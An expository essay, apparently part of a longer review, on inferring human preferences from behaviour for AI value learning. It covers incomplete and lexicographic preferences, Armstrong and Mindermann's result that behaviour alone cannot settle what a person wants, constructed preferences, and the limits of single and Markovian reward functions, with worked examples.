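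| Choice | How often she makes it | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 980 over 1,000, both with 30 minutes | 95% | 79% |
| 980 with 30 minutes over 900 with 40 | 50% | 66% |
| 900 with 40 minutes over 1,000 with 30 | 50% | 66% |

The model is wrong about all three pairs. It predicts a preference for the two pairs where she has none, and for the third it puts the value of saving 20 in rent at 1.33, when her choices between those two flats alone imply 2.94. Checking the model against these choices reveals the error, which was not the case with the commuter's log of two roads. But the observer must have offered her a small improvement, because choices between the flats at 900 and 1,000 alone would fit the model perfectly.

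She might not choose at random, though. Many people who can't rank two options keep the one they have. If she lives in the flat at 1,000, she refuses to swap it for the one at 900, and if she lives in the one at 900, she refuses to swap back. An observer could fit a single reward to this by adding her present flat to the state and assuming she dislikes moving. The two explanations lead to different predictions if she lives in the flat at 1,000 and an identical one next door is available at 980. Someone with incomplete preferences would move there, while someone who disliked moving enough would stay.

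### Whether a missing ranking implies several agents

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) bases a theory on this kind of inertia. It describes an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom when it has mushroom. The agent never goes in circles, so nobody can take its money by offering it a series of swaps. Wentworth points out that a committee would behave the same way if one member wanted pepperoni, the other wanted mushroom, and both had to approve any change. A committee of this kind can represent any preferences among a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles.

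The same approach covers preferences that depend on the past. In Wentworth's example, someone prefers New York to Boston after Washington, but Boston to New York after Philadelphia. If we treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states, the cycle disappears and a committee can represent the preferences. Wentworth suggested that this gives a theoretical basis for the idea that people have many subagents that negotiate over what to do.

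One reader objected in the comments that the theorem proves too much, because people who say the mind has subagents usually mean something more substantial than that its preferences are incomplete. Wentworth replied that excluding cycles is a serious restriction, since most possible patterns of preference contain them. On whether brains really contain subagents, Wentworth guessed that evolution would find such designs more easily, because changing a committee of subagents still leaves a committee, while most changes to other designs would produce an agent that wastes resources.

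The reader's objection seems right about behaviour. The tenant's preferences match those of a committee of two, one of whom values a minute at 5 and the other at 15. These values are just the ends of her range, and a single person with a vague sense of what her time is worth would choose the same way. The argument about evolution gives some reason to expect subagents, but it needs evidence about brains, which her choices of flats can't provide.

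Wentworth later gave up part of the theory for a different reason. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences do lose something. The tenant refuses to swap the flat at 1,000 for the one at 900, and refuses to swap the one at 900 for the one at 980. Accepting both swaps would have moved her from the flat at 1,000 to the one at 980, which she prefers. She could therefore gain by committing beforehand to accept some of these swaps at random, with the odds set so that she ends up in the flat at 900 as often as before. She would then end up in the flat at 980 more often and the one at 1,000 less often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. But *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against the claim that such agents end up with strictly worse results than they could have had.

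If the tenant accepts every swap that isn't clearly worse, she could go from the flat at 980 to the one at 900 and then to the one at 1,000, and end up paying 20 more for the same commute. Andersson and Hsieh describe two replies. The philosopher John Broome argues that ending up worse off need not be irrational if she disowns her earlier choice when she changes her mind. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so create a new reason to stick with it. If Chang is right, the tenant's later choices show what she committed herself to, but not that it was better when she chose it.

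### Looking for incomplete preferences in experiments

Experiments on choice usually make people pick one option, which hides cases where they have no ranking. Nielsen and Rigotti instead gave 639 people 50 comparisons between gambles. In each, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank both the same, or say they didn't know how to rank them. The payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $11 if it was and $9 if it wasn't.

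To discourage careless answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and later choose a gamble for them. The algorithm would ignore any comparison they answered with "I don't know". Participants seemed to understand the difference between this answer and a tie, since 93% ranked both the same when they compared a gamble with itself, and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.

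In the main experiment, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, but they gave this answer in only about 3% of comparisons. They gave it more often when the gambles were very different, which fits the small-improvement argument. Uncertainty about the word of the day doesn't seem to have been the main cause, because 37% still said at least once that they didn't know in a version that told them the exact probabilities.

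The same people also made the 50 comparisons without the options of a tie or "I don't know". They made the opposite choice in 14% of the comparisons where they stated a clear preference with those options available. Violations of transitivity were also more common, making up 4.0% of the forced choices compared with 1.7% of the clear preferences in the other version. More people reversed themselves on the pairs where more people said they didn't know, with correlations of about 0.8.

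If every reversal counts as a sign of incomplete preferences, 98% of people had them. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person with complete preferences who reversed herself at random 5% of the time would have about a 90% chance of at least one reversal in 45 comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they can't separate hidden incompleteness from random choice. The correlation is better evidence, but people may also make more random errors on difficult pairs.

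The 3% figure is probably too low for more important choices. Every outcome was an amount of money, so participants only had to decide how much they minded risk, and none of the choices resembled choosing between law and music. In another version, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payments behind symbols and complicated formulas, and 76% of people said at least once that they didn't know. That shows people will use the answer when they need it, though in this version they lacked information rather than being torn between the options.

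Other experiments use different signs of incomplete preferences. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) tested whether people preferred to put off a decision about goods. Most of those who sometimes did were otherwise consistent, and incomplete preferences explained the behaviour of most of them better than utility maximisation did. Some experiments let people deliberately choose at random. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half of the participants behaved as a version of Bewley's theory predicts. But people may also randomise because they are indifferent or want to hedge. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a test to separate these motives and found choices that even flexible models of complete preferences often couldn't explain.

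### People who refuse to trade

Suppose a woman is offered money to leave her spouse for a month, and she turns down 1,000 and then 10,000. Under a model with one reward, a month with her spouse is worth more than 10,000 to her, but she would accept some larger sum. The estimate of that sum depends mostly on the prior. If she would refuse every sum, the model is wrong, but offers of up to 10,000 can't show this.

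One alternative is to rank a person's goals, so that a lower goal counts only when the higher ones don't decide the choice. Economists call such preferences *lexicographic*, because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. If only exact ties counted, the lower goals would hardly ever matter. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, therefore treat small differences in a higher goal as ties.

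Hüyük and colleagues' method takes a list of choices between pairs of options and infers several reward functions, ranked by priority. Earlier methods learned only the order of attributes that somebody had already specified. Their examples are inspired by medicine and include cancer treatment, where a stronger dose may control the tumour better but do more harm to the rest of the body.

Ignoring small differences can lead to choices that no single reward explains. For example, a doctor might put tumour control first but ignore differences in it of up to five points.

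| Treatment | Tumour control | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 9 |
| B | 77 | 6 |
| C | 74 | 3 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the tumour scores are close and the preferred treatment has milder side effects. But she prefers A to C, because their tumour scores differ by six points, which is too much to ignore. If an observer sees each choice equally often, the best-fitting single reward rates all three treatments equally and gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen. With ranked rewards, the observer can explain all three choices and see which goal decided each one.

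Another option is to infer *constraints*, things a person won't do, alongside the rewards she pursues. Hüyük and colleagues treat these as a special case of ranked goals, in which the second goal counts only when the person has met every constraint. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes hard constraints, which an agent must never break, from soft ones, which carry a penalty. Its method starts from a known reward and infers which penalties, subtracted from it, best explain the agent's behaviour.

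A soft constraint still lets an agent trade violations against other goals at a fixed rate. In Glazier and colleagues' grids, the penalty is 4 for a straight step and 50 for breaking a constraint. An agent should therefore take up to 12 extra straight steps to avoid a forbidden square, but not 13. Describing someone who would take any detour, however long, requires a hard constraint.

Hard constraints cause problems when actions have uncertain results. In the same grids, one action in ten fails and becomes a random move. If there are eight possible moves, walking past a forbidden square carries a 1 in 80 risk of landing on it. Under the soft constraint, this risk lowers the expected reward by only about 0.6, less than a single step does. An agent that put avoiding the square above everything else would take a detour of any length to avoid this risk. A father who put his child's safety above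 everything else could never take the child for a drive. Most parents do drive their children, so people who say they would never trade something may mean that they would refuse an explicit offer, not that they would refuse every small risk.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer constraints and several sets of preferences together. They argue that a single reward that matches all the behaviour can become too complex and stop working after small changes. They sort unlabelled paths into groups, infer a set of weights for each group, and look for squares that every group avoids. In their test, ten simulated paths came from a walker who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither walker could cross water.

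The method identified the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither walker had happened to visit. Although the walkers represent different people, the same record could come from one person, as with the two neighbours who shared a car. The constraints would then be the things she won't do, whatever her goal. But an observer would need to see her pass up a good opportunity before concluding that she had refused it. And because the method considers only squares that nobody visited, a person who broke her own rule once would seem not to have the rule.

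## The view that behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

Someone who seems to break her own rule may have slipped, or she may never have had the rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer may be unable to tell which, however long they watch her.

The observer in this argument understands the environment perfectly and knows the person's whole policy, so he can predict what she would do even in situations she will never face. Seeing someone in new environments often reduces the ordinary ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, but it doesn't reduce this ambiguity, because he already knows how she would act in all of them.

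### Any reward can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a *planner-reward pair* (p, R), where p is her planner and R is her reward function. The pair fits a person with policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that her planner produces π when given R.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) produces π from that reward function. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

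Suppose a canteen offers fruit or cake for dessert, and a man picks fruit when he orders a day ahead but cake when he chooses at the counter. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate* pairs, which would fit anybody's behaviour. For this man they are as follows.

| Planner | Reward for fruit and cake, ordering ahead | Reward for fruit and cake, at the counter | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
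| Indifferent | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Fruit ahead of time and cake at the counter, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Whichever has the higher immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 | Whichever has the lower immediate reward |

With the indifferent planner, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. With the greedy planner, he wants to do exactly what he does, so he never makes a mistake. With the anti-greedy planner, he dislikes everything he does and always picks the worse dessert.

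All three pairs predict his dessert choices perfectly, but an assistant that wants to maximise his reward should act very differently under each. If he is indifferent, the assistant can bring him anything. If he is greedy, it should bring him what he would have chosen, and if he is anti-greedy, it should always bring him the other dessert.

How badly could such an assistant do? *Regret* is the reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy π the assistant could follow,

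max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

Some reward function makes the assistant's regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. We can see why by taking the reward function R with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, and reversing it. The best policy for R is the worst for −R, so any policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the whole gap, and at least one must be half the gap or more. If one dessert is worth 1 and the other −1, an assistant that always brings fruit might lose 2 each time. One that tosses a coin loses 1 on average, whichever dessert the man wants, and it can't guarantee a smaller average loss.

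### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. By this measure, the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation of the man's behaviour can be.

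We can turn any program that produces a pair fitting the man into one that produces his policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. We can also turn a program for the policy into one for the greedy pair by adding a short instruction such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this policy does and 0 for anything else". Similar instructions produce the other two degenerate pairs. Suppose the shortest program for his policy is a million bits, and each instruction adds at most 100 bits. Then every pair that fits needs at least 999,900 bits, and each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100.

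Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's true reward function from its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the description.

These results depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true pair is written "0" and every other pair takes billions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which their added instructions are short, but they don't prove how short. A reviewer of an earlier draft for the machine learning conference NIPS (2018), where the paper appeared, objected that if the instructions were long, a huge number of pairs would count as among the simplest.

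Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about a person's mistakes, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how large such mistakes are in every situation, whereas in the degenerate pairs the person either makes no mistakes or makes the same one at every step.

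This argument is weaker than the theorems, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available. If the man's brain contains something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for his behaviour might include both. The true pair would then be slightly simpler than any degenerate pair. But the reversed pair would be only two minus signs longer than the true one, so the observer would be relying on a difference of a few bits in a million to tell them apart.

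Two theories of what a person wants can make identical predictions yet lead to vastly different results if an AI system acts on them. Physics also has theories that no experiment could tell apart, but for making predictions it doesn't matter which one we use. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. For human wants, a reader gave the example of a system that concludes that people drink coffee by mistake and don't really want it. Another system might conclude that people want heroin and that their mistake is not trying it, since anyone who tried it would then act as if they wanted it.

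### How conflicting goals make this worse

Nobody believes the degenerate pairs, and a programmer could exclude them by hand. But when a person has conflicting goals, several ordinary explanations can also fit their behaviour equally well.

| Explanation | Reward for fruit and cake, ordering ahead | Reward for fruit and cake, at the counter | When he makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | At the counter |
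| He wants to enjoy lunch but orders what he thinks he ought to eat | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | Ordering ahead |
| He wants both, and each goal matters more at a different time | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Never |

Two of these are more plausible forms of the strange pairs from before. If he wants both things, his rewards are the same as the greedy planner's. An observer who lets the importance of each goal change freely can describe any behaviour as free of mistakes, just as enough rationales can explain any choices. With only two desserts, wanting to enjoy lunch reverses the ranking that comes from wanting to be healthy. It seems absurd that a person with one goal might want the reverse, but if he has two conflicting goals, the reverse of one may be the other.

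The obvious remedy is to assume that people are nearly rational, as Shah and colleagues did when they trained a planner and a reward together. Here that assumption favours the explanation with two goals, because under that explanation the man makes no mistakes. If the observer rules it out, the assumption doesn't help decide whether the man wants health or enjoyment. As long as he orders ahead as often as he chooses at the counter, he is wrong half the time under either goal.

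Opposite goals can fit the same act even if the person makes no mistakes. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one other hand could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold or call, and she calls. She may want money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a lot of money, and have worked out from his confidence that he will win. In this round, her two possible reward functions are exact opposites.

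### Whether this is Hume's problem

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of a well-known philosophical problem. David Hume argued that facts about what is never imply what ought to be without some further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, similarly, behaviour never implies a reward function without some assumption about the planner. They call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. One example would be the assumption that the plans a person makes in advance are better evidence of what he wants than his actions when tempted.

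The comparison with Hume isn't exact, because "he wants fruit" seems to be a claim about the man, and it doesn't imply that he ought to have fruit. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) treats values as psychological facts. If that is right, the observer lacks evidence, and evidence other than behaviour might settle what the man wants. Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* is closer to Hume. It describes attributing preferences to someone as a stance we take in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict what the person will do. On this view, choosing between health and enjoyment would be partly a decision about how to treat the man.

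In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) considers the reply that we can assume a person has a utility function and use data only to estimate it. Spizzirri answers that this just moves the gap between facts and values, because the assumption is itself a normative commitment. That seems right, but people can still make the assumption if they state it openly and have good reasons for it.

Economists proved in the 1990s that behaviour doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor all at once, as Rawat and Rust explain. For decades, economists have inferred some of these from behaviour by assuming the others. They often assume a known discount factor and *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Sometimes they can assume the reward instead. For example, if a player who is serving gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it,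 an economist can use the player's choices to study the player's beliefs.

### Whether shared assumptions are enough

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. If a programmer could write those assumptions down, the theorem would no longer rule out inferring what people want from their behaviour.

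De Font-Reaulx proposes one such assumption, that people value many things as means to other things. We can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though we have never seen him near a scorpion, because it would threaten his health. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what o is worth in itself, and each impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of some other outcome. Suppose that having flu is worth −50 to a woman called Miriam, and that she believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. The vaccine's impact is then 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the injection itself is worth −2 to her, being vaccinated is worth 8.

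An observer can use these connections to infer one value from another. If the man in the canteen also runs every morning and reads the labels on food, he probably does care about his health. But the method works only if people's values mostly fit their beliefs, so it provides a normative assumption and doesn't refute the theorem. It also doesn't show how much the man cares about his health compared with cake, since he may bake at weekends and plan his holidays around restaurants too.

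People also agree less about how to interpret behaviour than the scorpion example suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. The order of questions can also affect how people judge their own values. People probably agree most when a mistake serves none of a person's goals, and least when it serves one goal at the expense of another.

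Some researchers doubt that the theorem matters much in practice. Another reviewer for NIPS pointed out that existing methods perform well without any guarantee of finding the true reward, and complained that the paper contained no human data. The regret bound concerns the worst case, which could involve a reward function that no human has, so it doesn't show that a typical error is large. But the three explanations of the man's desserts are all realistic, and an assistant that chose the wrong one could give him the wrong dessert half the time.

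### Evidence other than choices

Alice's choice doesn't reveal whether she wants money or Bob, but how she makes it might. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone reading the programs could tell what she wanted if the variables meant what their names suggested, but nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

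Dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests that researchers might work backwards from this signal to the reward itself, or combine brain recordings with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to make its results less ambiguous. It also lists serious obstacles. The brain has many rewards, such as those for food, sleep and affection, and they change as people satisfy them and over a lifetime. Different reward functions might also fit the same recordings.

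Even a perfect measurement would leave open how to use it. If the man's dopamine neurons responded strongly to cake, he might still care more about his health. De Font-Reaulx similarly distinguishes reward from value, using the example of Miriam, who doesn't find being vaccinated rewarding but values it because it helps her avoid flu.

Response times are easier to collect. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, assumes that the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

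default + attention × difference in value

Someone who chooses each of two options half the time may value them equally, or she may not have noticed the difference. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate values from attention, because for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the data. But response times may help. In an experiment where 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference. Response times might therefore help distinguish a commuter who strongly prefers one route from one who is torn, although a choice of route, unlike a judgement about angles, has no correct answer to check against.

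Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, tested their method on choices between sooner and later payments. They fitted a model to 100 choices by each person and predicted 40 others, with an average error rate of 6%. Using response times improved the predictions and gave higher discount factors, so the same people looked more patient. Their main model assumes that a person gathers evidence for each option until the evidence reaches a threshold. This is an assumption about the planner, but researchers can partly test it by predicting how long people take to choose.

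Watching someone learn helps in a similar way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies *no-regret* learners, whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can infer only the learner's preferred action in each state, not how it ranks the others. If the observer instead assumes that the learner is noisily rational, he can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the learner visits each state.

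A system could also intervene instead of just watching. In simulations for *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), 1,824 of 4,000 runs ended in a "confirmation trap", in which the agent became almost certain that an option would yield a reward, though the option's true average reward was 0.5. Active testing could identify the bias under a wide range of conditions. But the researchers had set the true reward themselves, so they knew what counted as a mistake.

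Asking the man what he wants is the simplest way to find out, but his answer is also behaviour, and his policy already includes everything he would say. If he says he wishes he ate less cake, he may be mistaken or trying to impress someone. To learn what he wants from his answer, an observer has to assume that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. That assumption is reasonable for many things, but it requires the man to have an answer before anyone asks.

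### Preferences that people construct when asked

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people sometimes seem to have no settled preference between two options. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* describes one pair of gambles from this research, a 28 in 36 chance of winning $10 and a 3 in 36 chance of winning $100. Most people choose the $10 gamble, but when asked to price each one, most put a higher price on the $100 gamble. The gambles pay $7.78 and $8.33 on average, so either preference is sensible, but holding both is inconsistent.

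Slovic concludes in *The construction of preference* that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. An observer could still insist that one reward function lies behind both the choices and the prices. He could say that people choose correctly but set the wrong prices because the $100 distracts them, or that the prices are right and the choices are wrong. The answers fit both explanations. They also fit a person who wants both a good chance of winning and a large prize, and has no fixed rate for trading one against the other until she has to settle on one to answer the question.

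Simon (2007) found evidence that people construct preferences for the decision in front of them, without committing to keep them later. Preferences also reverse in matters more serious than small gambles. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that people can judge one treatment more ethical than another by one method, and less ethical by an equivalent method.

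This doesn't mean that people construct all their preferences from nothing. *Values and preferences* argues that whether preferences are constructed depends on what "constructed" means, and that all of them are if it just means sensitive to context. In that sense a thirsty person constructs a preference for water, but an observer can still discover it. The problem for the observer is more serious when two equally good ways of asking a person produce opposite answers and she has no reason to trust one more than the other. This seems most likely when her goals conflict and she has never had to choose between them.

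If people form some preferences only when they have to choose, a system that presents the choice can influence what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, records their purchases, and infers that they really like the products. Everything these people buy is consistent with two explanations. The advertisements may have changed what they want, or may have made them act against what they still want.

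## Can one reward function express several goals?

Even an observer who knew everything a person wanted might be unable to express it as one reward function, depending on what form the function may take. A weighted sum of her goals is the most restrictive form. Assigning a single number to each outcome is less restrictive, but if she chooses repeatedly, the function must also assign a number to each step, and these numbers may have to depend on what she did before.

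### A compromise that no weighted sum picks

Suppose a woman has three job offers and cares about pay and free time. She scores each job from 0 to 1 on both, and w is the weight she gives pay.

| Job | Pay | Free time | Weighted sum | Worse of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 0 | w | 0 |
| Library | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0 |
| School | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The school job is a compromise like the one in Vamplew and colleagues' example, so no weighting of the two goals gives it the highest total. But someone who judges each job by the goal it serves worse will choose it.

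A single number for each job still describes her, namely 0 for the bank, 0 for the library and 0.4 for the school. If she values gambles by the average of these numbers, she satisfies all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. A coin toss between the bank and the library is worth 0 to her, because either way she would end up with nothing on one of her goals. So the weighted sum fails here and the single number doesn't. (She escapes Harsanyi's theorem because she violates Pareto indifference.)

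Another woman might first average each goal's scores over the possible outcomes and then judge the option by the lower average. The coin toss averages 0.5 on each goal, so she prefers it to the school. No utility function over jobs can represent her preferences, because she values the bank and the library at 0 each but a coin toss between them at 0.5, which violates independence.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains when each method makes sense. A patient who will have a treatment only once should care how good her own outcome is likely to be, since she will never experience the average. A company that processes many videos a day can reasonably judge its average speed and power use. The two methods always agree if the utility function is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can favour different policies. Taking a job is more like having the treatment,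 but people also make many choices repeatedly.

### One evening of each

Suppose a woman is free on Tuesday and Thursday evenings, and can spend each one exercising or seeing friends. Every week she wants to spend one evening exercising and the other seeing friends, in either order. No Markovian reward can express this preference if the state records only which evening it is.

Together, her two good weeks contain a Tuesday and a Thursday of exercise, and a Tuesday and a Thursday with friends. Her two bad weeks, one all exercise and one all friends, contain the same four evenings. The two pairs therefore have the same total reward, so the good weeks can't both be better than both bad weeks. Discounting doesn't help, since it reduces the reward for every Thursday by the same factor.

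Bowling and colleagues discuss an abstract version of this example, with two states and a requirement to act differently in each. Their discussion belongs to a line of work, begun by *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), on whether a reward can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho restate the main result in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) as saying that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markovian reward can separate from the unacceptable ones.

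One solution to the woman's problem is to add what she did on Tuesday to the state, so that the reward can favour the other activity on Thursday. A *reward machine* generalises this by giving the reward function a small memory that changes when certain events happen. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express some rankings of policies that Markovian rewards can't.

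The other solution is to give each goal its own reward. One reward could count evenings of exercise and another evenings with friends, with a minimum of one evening for each. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), Miura shows that a list of Markovian rewards with such minimums can pick out any set of deterministic policies.

### Work and play

The woman in that example wanted a balance, which a weighted sum can't express. Pitis shows that a person can have problems even if she just adds her goals together.

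Every day, a woman can either work or play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because she cares mostly about today's fun. Work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later. She values each plan separately for each goal, then adds the two values.

| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
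| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

She decides to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same table and makes the same decision, so she plays every day and ends up with the worst of the four plans. (Some other plans are even worse. Working once and then always playing is worth 0.80.)

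This woman's behaviour looks like Alice's procrastination, which a single goal and a bias could explain, but here each goal has a constant discount rate and neither involves a mistake. Foresight would have shortened Alice's delay but wouldn't help this woman much. She gets 0.5 from playing today and 0.3 from working today whatever she does later, so she would play even if she knew she would never stop. She could still start working if she treated today's choice as a precedent, as in Ainslie's account, because always working is worth 3.00 and always playing only 1.00.

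Averaging what the two goals recommend isn't a good compromise either. If she tossed a coin every morning to choose between them, her total would be 2.00, less than if she always worked. Abel and Ho make the same point with a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and two small ones, one on each side of its path. Averaging the best routes to each small piece sends the rat straight to the big one, so it misses both small pieces.

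A Markovian reward can't single out her best plan, because nothing in the state changes from one day to the next. If play and work have different rewards, she should choose the one with the higher reward every day. If the rewards are equal, all plans are equally good. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves more generally that when rewards with different discount factors are added up, there may be no fixed policy, randomised or not, that comes close to the best.

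### Why the axioms conflict

Pitis proves that the trouble isn't specific to these numbers. The theorem uses the following conditions.

- Each goal's preferences, and the person's overall preferences, satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- Each goal's preferences, and the overall ones, are *dynamically consistent*, which means that what she prefers today for tomorrow is what she will prefer tomorrow.
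- If all her goals are indifferent between two plans, so is she (Pareto indifference).
- The method of combining goals works whatever the goals are, including when they have different discount factors.
- Every goal can make some difference to the overall preferences.

No overall preference can meet all of these conditions if there are at least three policies that are not mixtures of one another. This result also relies on an unstated assumption that preferences don't depend on the past.

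The proof compares two plans that start with the same action and differ from tomorrow onwards. Let D₁ be how much better one plan is than the other for play, as judged tomorrow, and let D₂ be the same for work. Today's rewards are identical, so they cancel out. By Harsanyi's theorem, her overall value is a weighted sum of the goals' values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. If we discount each goal separately and then add, the difference between the plans today is

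w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

Dynamic consistency also lets us add the goals first and then discount the total by one overall factor, γ, which gives

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

The two results must be equal for every pair of plans. For plans that are equally good for work, D₂ is 0, so γ must equal γ₁, which is 0.5. For plans that are equally good for play, γ must equal γ₂, which is 0.9, but γ can't have both values.

Economists had found a similar conflict earlier. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that when people with different discount factors choose together, any method that respects unanimity and gives more than one of them a say must be time inconsistent. They also apply this result to different motives within one person. Suppose a person has two motives, with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, and adds up the value of a reward under each. A reward of 10 today is worth 20 in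 total and a reward of 15 tomorrow is worth 19.5, so she takes the 10. If both rewards are a day further off, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so she plans to wait for the 15, but she will take the 10 when the day comes.

Each motive is consistent, yet the person looks biased towards the present. If she had many equally important motives, with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, her average weight on a reward d days away would be 1/(1 + d). This is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1, so a reversal that seems to come from a single biased goal could come from combining many consistent motives.

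Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv also assume *time invariance*, meaning that preferences between outcomes at given delays are the same on every date. Without this assumption, the total can be consistent if the weights change over time. A single goal with a constant discount factor has both properties, so the goals' own preferences don't show which one the total should keep.

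### What each view could give up

| View | Condition its defenders could drop |
|---|---|
| All goals on one scale | Different discount factors, or the assumption that the past doesn't matter |
| Consistent goals, imperfectly pursued | Different discount factors, if her impatience for play is a mistake |
| Several agents | Dynamic consistency if they take turns, or independence if they bargain |
| Values with no fixed exchange rate | Completeness or continuity |
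| Behaviour doesn't settle what she wants | None in particular, since testing any of them takes assumptions about her planner |

Pitis raises the possibility that all goals ought to share an objective discount factor, which would remove the conflict. A shared factor seems more plausible for two savings goals than for work and play, because caring mostly about today's fun may be part of wanting fun.

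Dropping completeness works well if she prefers one plan to another only when it is better for both goals. Each goal is dynamically consistent, so the preferences they agree on are too. But she then has no ranking between working and playing today, so the theory doesn't predict which she will do.

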